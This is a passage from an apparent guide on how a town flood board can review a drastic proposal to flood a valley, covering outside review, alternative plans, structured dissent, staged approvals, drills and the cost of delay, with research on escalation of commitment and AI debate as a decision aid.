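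A review that happens regardless of what the loan officer reports may avoid this problem. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) examined a bank in Argentina that usually moved loan officers to new clients after three years. At the end of the second year, firms that officers had rated slightly risky defaulted no more often than those rated safest, after adjusting for other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a successor was likely to arrive soon, the gap was 28 percentage points. Officers had good reason to report bad news themselves, because it hurt their careers two to four times as much if a successor exposed it. The town should therefore send every drastic proposal to outside reviewers, whether or not staff report doubts about it.

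Other tests have been less encouraging. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, found only conditional support in a working organisation for separating the first decision from later ones. *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), tried to replicate and extend Staw's experiment. FORRT records the outcome as mixed and notes that the first of the two experiments found no evidence of "temporal stability", which presumably means an effect that lasts. A board making a single urgent decision may not need a lasting effect.

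The 2025 replication of Staw's experiment suggests why new judges help less than hoped. In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, 400 participants gave a failing division an average of $8.4 million if they had chosen it and $7.0 million if they had inherited it. The gap was wider when the division had done well, at $11.5 million against $9.0 million. Participants seem to have favoured their own choice whether it had done well or badly.

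*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) found the same pattern in two experiments. People who liked the first choice but had not made it reinvested about as much as those who had. Making the choice had no additional effect once preference was taken into account. An outsider who has argued for years that the valley should take the water is therefore a poor replacement for a board member. The town should ask reviewers about their views before an emergency.

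People new to a decision can also take on someone else's commitment to it. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) had 55 students take over a failing investment from a stranger. Those told to imagine how the stranger had thought and felt invested more than those told to stay objective, by 0.58 standard deviations. A second experiment, about a disappointing employee, had a similar result. In a third, economics students invested more after writing about a time they had worked with others than after writing about working alone. The three experiments had only 142 participants in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, there is no harm in keeping the chair from opening the briefing with "put yourselves in our position".

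### 3. Get alternatives from people who haven't seen the proposal

The best way to test the claim that a proposal is the only option is to have people who haven't seen it look for alternatives. While the engineer is at the levee, the board asks a separate team how it would save the townspeople with the buses, boats and roads available. The team doesn't know that the planner has proposed flooding the valley. Its plan has to include routes, drivers and an estimated chance of success, because the board needs those details to compare evacuation with flooding.

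More commentary on the planner's proposal would still leave the flood board with only one plan, and it may not help the board judge that plan. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, with the help of an AI's recommendation. Adding a language model's analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how much they relied on the recommendation.

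The town could give the task to a second AI system, which would need its own map and should preferably be built on a different model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for using a different model. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in panels of seven varied AI models and fell from 51% to 48% in panels of seven copies of one model, though the drop could be due to chance. The panels chose between two answers, so the results provide little evidence about inventing a third.

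A separate team can be too hopeful as well as too narrow. People who have spent an hour designing an evacuation will want it to work, and they may rate its chances too highly. If the board relies on that rating when it refuses to flood the valley, the town bears the consequences of any error. Someone outside the team, ideally a driver who knows the roads, should estimate the plan's chance of success.

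### 4. Organise the disagreement

Members who have doubts may keep quiet, especially if the chair has already spoken. A board can draw out objections in several ways.

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the plan, which guarantees an objection, but everyone knows the advocate may not mean it. Authentic dissent comes from someone who really disagrees. In a 2002 experiment, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Real disagreement within a group did more than a devil's advocate to stop the group from looking only for information that supported its preferred option. A board can't order sincere disagreement, but it can have members write down their votes before anyone speaks, then ask whoever is in the minority to speak first.

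In a premortem, members imagine that the plan has already failed and write down why. In a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, people who did a premortem on a university's plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than people who criticised it in other ways. Lower confidence is useful only if the plan is bad, and a frightened board might drop a good one. The flood board should therefore do two premortems, one imagining that it flooded the valley and the town drowned anyway, and one imagining that it refused and the town drowned.

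An AI system can play devil's advocate too. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said that this made dissent less lonely: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Others doubted that it changed the outcome enough to justify the mental effort.

Two AI systems can also debate each other, with a person as judge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In the others, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Carro and colleagues ran a similar comparison on scientific topics that few people know about, and arranged for roughly half their judges to start with the wrong general belief. These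 are the shares of correct judgements before and after:

| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |

A flood board that listens only to its planner resembles the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study who had a single adviser. When that adviser wrongly contradicted a judge who had been right, the judge stayed right only 49% of the time.

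Carro and colleagues also compared ways of combining several people's judgements after a debate. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43% to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident votes raised it from 46% to 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate for 3 to 10 minutes did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before and 62% after. The flood board could therefore save time by voting as soon as the debate ends.

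After a debate, the judges were still wrong in 30% to 42% of cases, and none of them was responsible for anyone's life. Debates may also help less as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate, but success fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger. The judges also won't learn about the farm track from a debate if neither debater knows about it.

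### 5. Judge reviewers on how they decide

Members who expect to lose their seats after any death in the town may gamble on a drastic plan meant to save everyone. The town can reduce that pressure by judging members on what they asked, what they checked and why they decided as they did.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people less committed to a losing course. The three most effective were judging people on their decision process, making bad outcomes less threatening, and setting minimum targets that would force a change of policy if missed.

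It is less clear that judging people on their process improves decisions in general. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) pooled nine laboratory experiments with 1,080 participants and found no reliable overall difference between judging process and judging outcomes. Judging outcomes worked 0.48 standard deviations better for complex tasks, while judging process worked 0.96 better for simple ones. Deciding whether to flood a valley is surely complex, which counts against this step. But results varied widely even among tasks of similar complexity, and the paper lists one experiment with nobody in the process group, which looks like an error.

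A town would also struggle to keep a promise to ignore the outcome. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* repeats a 1988 experiment in which people rated the same decision more highly when it had turned out well. An inquiry into the flood could guard against this by having some members assess the board's written reasons before they learn who died.

Another danger is that reviewers who must justify their process may keep gathering information to protect themselves. The valley stays dry while they do, so for the town the delay amounts to a refusal. The record should therefore show how long each check took and what the board expected to learn from it. The evidence is mixed, so the town should adopt this step mainly because it is fair to the members and takes only minutes.

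### 6. Approve in stages, with an expiry time

A request for immediate action often combines urgent steps with steps that can wait. Sending a crew to the gate is urgent, but the board can hear from the engineer before deciding whether to let the crew open it. The board can approve each step separately and set a condition for stopping, such as "do not open the gate if the river at the bridge has fallen below 20 feet".

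Simonson and Staw's finding on minimum targets supports this step, though they studied losing courses of action rather than new, drastic ones. A target could also stop the board from continuing an evacuation that isn't working. For example, the board could decide to reconsider flooding the valley if fewer than half of the people in the lowest streets have left after an hour.

The final approval should also expire. If the crew hasn't opened the gate by a stated time, it has to ask again, because the facts that justified the order may have changed. A washed-out road could delay the crew by ten minutes and cause the order to lapse while the town still needs it, so the board should stay on the line to the gate and decide on an extension before the order runs out.

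Early stages can be hard to reverse, as placing the explosives at Birds Point was. Even when a gate crew can simply drive home, a board that sent the crew out in front of the whole town may feel it has to finish the job.

### 7. Practise between emergencies

The board needs to know how often it approves unsound proposals and how often it rejects sound ones. To find out, the organisers of drills can mix the two kinds without telling the members which are which. Each unsound proposal should have a fault that the members could find in time, such as a missing road. In each sound one, the drastic action should be necessary.

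Research on AI advice already measures both kinds of error. *From Text to Trust* measures overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that people followed, and underreliance is the share of its correct recommendations that they didn't follow. Similarly, a board that approves three of ten unsound proposals and refuses two of ten sound ones has a wrongful approval rate of 30% and a wrongful refusal rate of 20%. An overall score can hide the difference, because a board could score 90% by refusing everything if nine drills in ten used unsound proposals.

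A board can't learn much about its error rate from a few drills. If it approves none of ten unsound cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it approves none of 30, the limit falls to about 10%. Few towns could stage that many full exercises, but board members could work through short written cases in an evening.

Drills can also teach people to speak up. Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, argue that crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information and challenge one another, can ease the rigid responses that threats produce. They synthesize earlier work and do not test the idea on boards. Drills may also mislead, because they pose no real danger and members may take more time over their doubts than they would in a real flood.

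### The flood case with three hours, and with twenty minutes

The board doesn't have to follow the steps in numerical order, and some can run at the same time. The reversible part of step 6 should come first, because it takes minutes and keeps both plans possible. Here is a schedule for the full three hours, with a shorter one for an emergency that leaves only twenty minutes:

| Step | Three hours | Twenty minutes |
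|---|---|---|
| 6, first stage: send the gate crew, warn the valley, start loading buses | 0:00–0:10 | 0:00–0:02 |
| 1: confirm the threat | 0:10–1:10 | 0:02–0:12, by phone |
| 3: work out alternatives | 0:10–1:10 | 0:02–0:12, from existing plans |
| 2: outside reviewers read the findings and vote privately | 1:10–1:30 | Drop |
| 4: two premortems and an AI debate | 1:30–1:55 | Drop |
| 5: members write down their votes and reasons | 1:55–2:05 | Drop |
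| 6, final stage: refuse, or approve with conditions | 2:05–2:15 | 0:12–0:17 |

In the longer version, suppose the board starts with a 50% chance that the threat is real. The engineer finds muddy water coming up behind the levee and raises the chance to 90%. The team working on alternatives phones a bus driver, learns that the farm track is soft, and estimates that the evacuation has a 50% chance of success. The warning has cut expected deaths in the valley from 60 to 30. If flooding still has an 80% chance of working, it would save 540 more lives in the town than the evacuation, so the board should approve it. The order might expire at 3:00 and forbid opening the gate until the sirens have sounded.

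The same steps could lead to a refusal. If the levee looks sound and the upstream gauges are falling, the chance that the threat is real might drop to 10%. If the track is also firm enough to give the evacuation a 75% chance of succeeding, flooding would save only 10 lives in the town and kill 30 people in the valley. The board should refuse the proposal and keep the buses running.

If the levee looks sound but the track is soft, flooding would save 60 people in the town and kill 30 in the valley. Under the rule, flooding is the better choice, but the board still has 45 minutes and a crew at the gate. It can make its approval conditional on the levee starting to leak, provided a leak would leave enough time for the water to spread.

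With only twenty minutes, the board should keep the steps that help it judge how likely the threat is and how well the alternative would work. Someone phones the levee crew and a person who can see the gauge. Two people who haven't read the proposal take the town's existing evacuation plan and call a driver. An AI debate would take more than half the time, since Rahman and colleagues' sessions averaged about 11 minutes. Outside reviewers wouldn't finish reading before the deadline. Members can reduce the newcomer test to a single question, vote on paper, and run a recorder instead of writing down their reasons.

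The board loses some protection when it drops these steps. A chair who wants to flood the valley will meet less resistance, and nobody will examine the members' loyalty to last week's decision. That makes preparation more important, because the board can pull an evacuation plan from a drawer in two minutes even if it took a month to write in summer.

### When the review itself costs lives

People in the town may object that the water gets closer with every minute of review. They are right that a careful refusal or a late approval can kill as many people as a careless approval. *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment* notes that outside oversight and divided responsibility need substantial resources and have other adverse effects.

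The board can use the break-even delay to decide how long a review can take. Suppose the threat has a 50% chance of being real and flooding the valley at once has an 80% chance of working. Flooding at once would lead to 260 expected deaths, 200 in the town and 60 in the valley. If the review gives a definite answer about the threat and the warning halves the valley's deaths, expected deaths fall to 215, plus 10 for each percentage point by which the delay cuts the chance of success. The review is therefore worthwhile if the delay cuts that chance by less than 4.5 points. If the chance falls by two points an hour, the full schedule of two and a quarter hours would just break even.

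If the threat has a 90% chance of being real, the limit falls to about 1.8 points, or 55 minutes at the same rate. The board should then use something closer to the short schedule, even though it has three hours. These figures leave out any gain from finding a better evacuation, which would justify a longer search. They also depend on an estimate of how fast the chance of success falls, which the board should get from an engineer as well as from the planner.

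Reviews can also do harm by giving too many people a veto. Suppose four of ten drastic proposals are justified, and four reviewing bodies can each block any proposal. If each body independently blocks half of the unjustified proposals and mistakenly blocks 10% of the justified ones, together they would stop 94% of the needless floods and 34% of the necessary ones. Stopping the needless floods would save about 340 people if each flood killed 60. But stopping the necessary ones would lead to a net loss of about 1,900 lives if each would have saved a net 1,380, as in the case with a strong forecast and no alternative. More people would therefore die than if every proposal were approved without review.

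The people with authority should therefore make a single decision, weighing the outside reviewers' votes, the premortems and the AI debate as evidence. None of these steps should be able to block the proposal on its own, and neither should one unconvinced reviewer. The town should also set an end date for the review beforehand, so that the board doesn't reject the proposal by default. The chair should call the vote while there is still time to carry out either plan.
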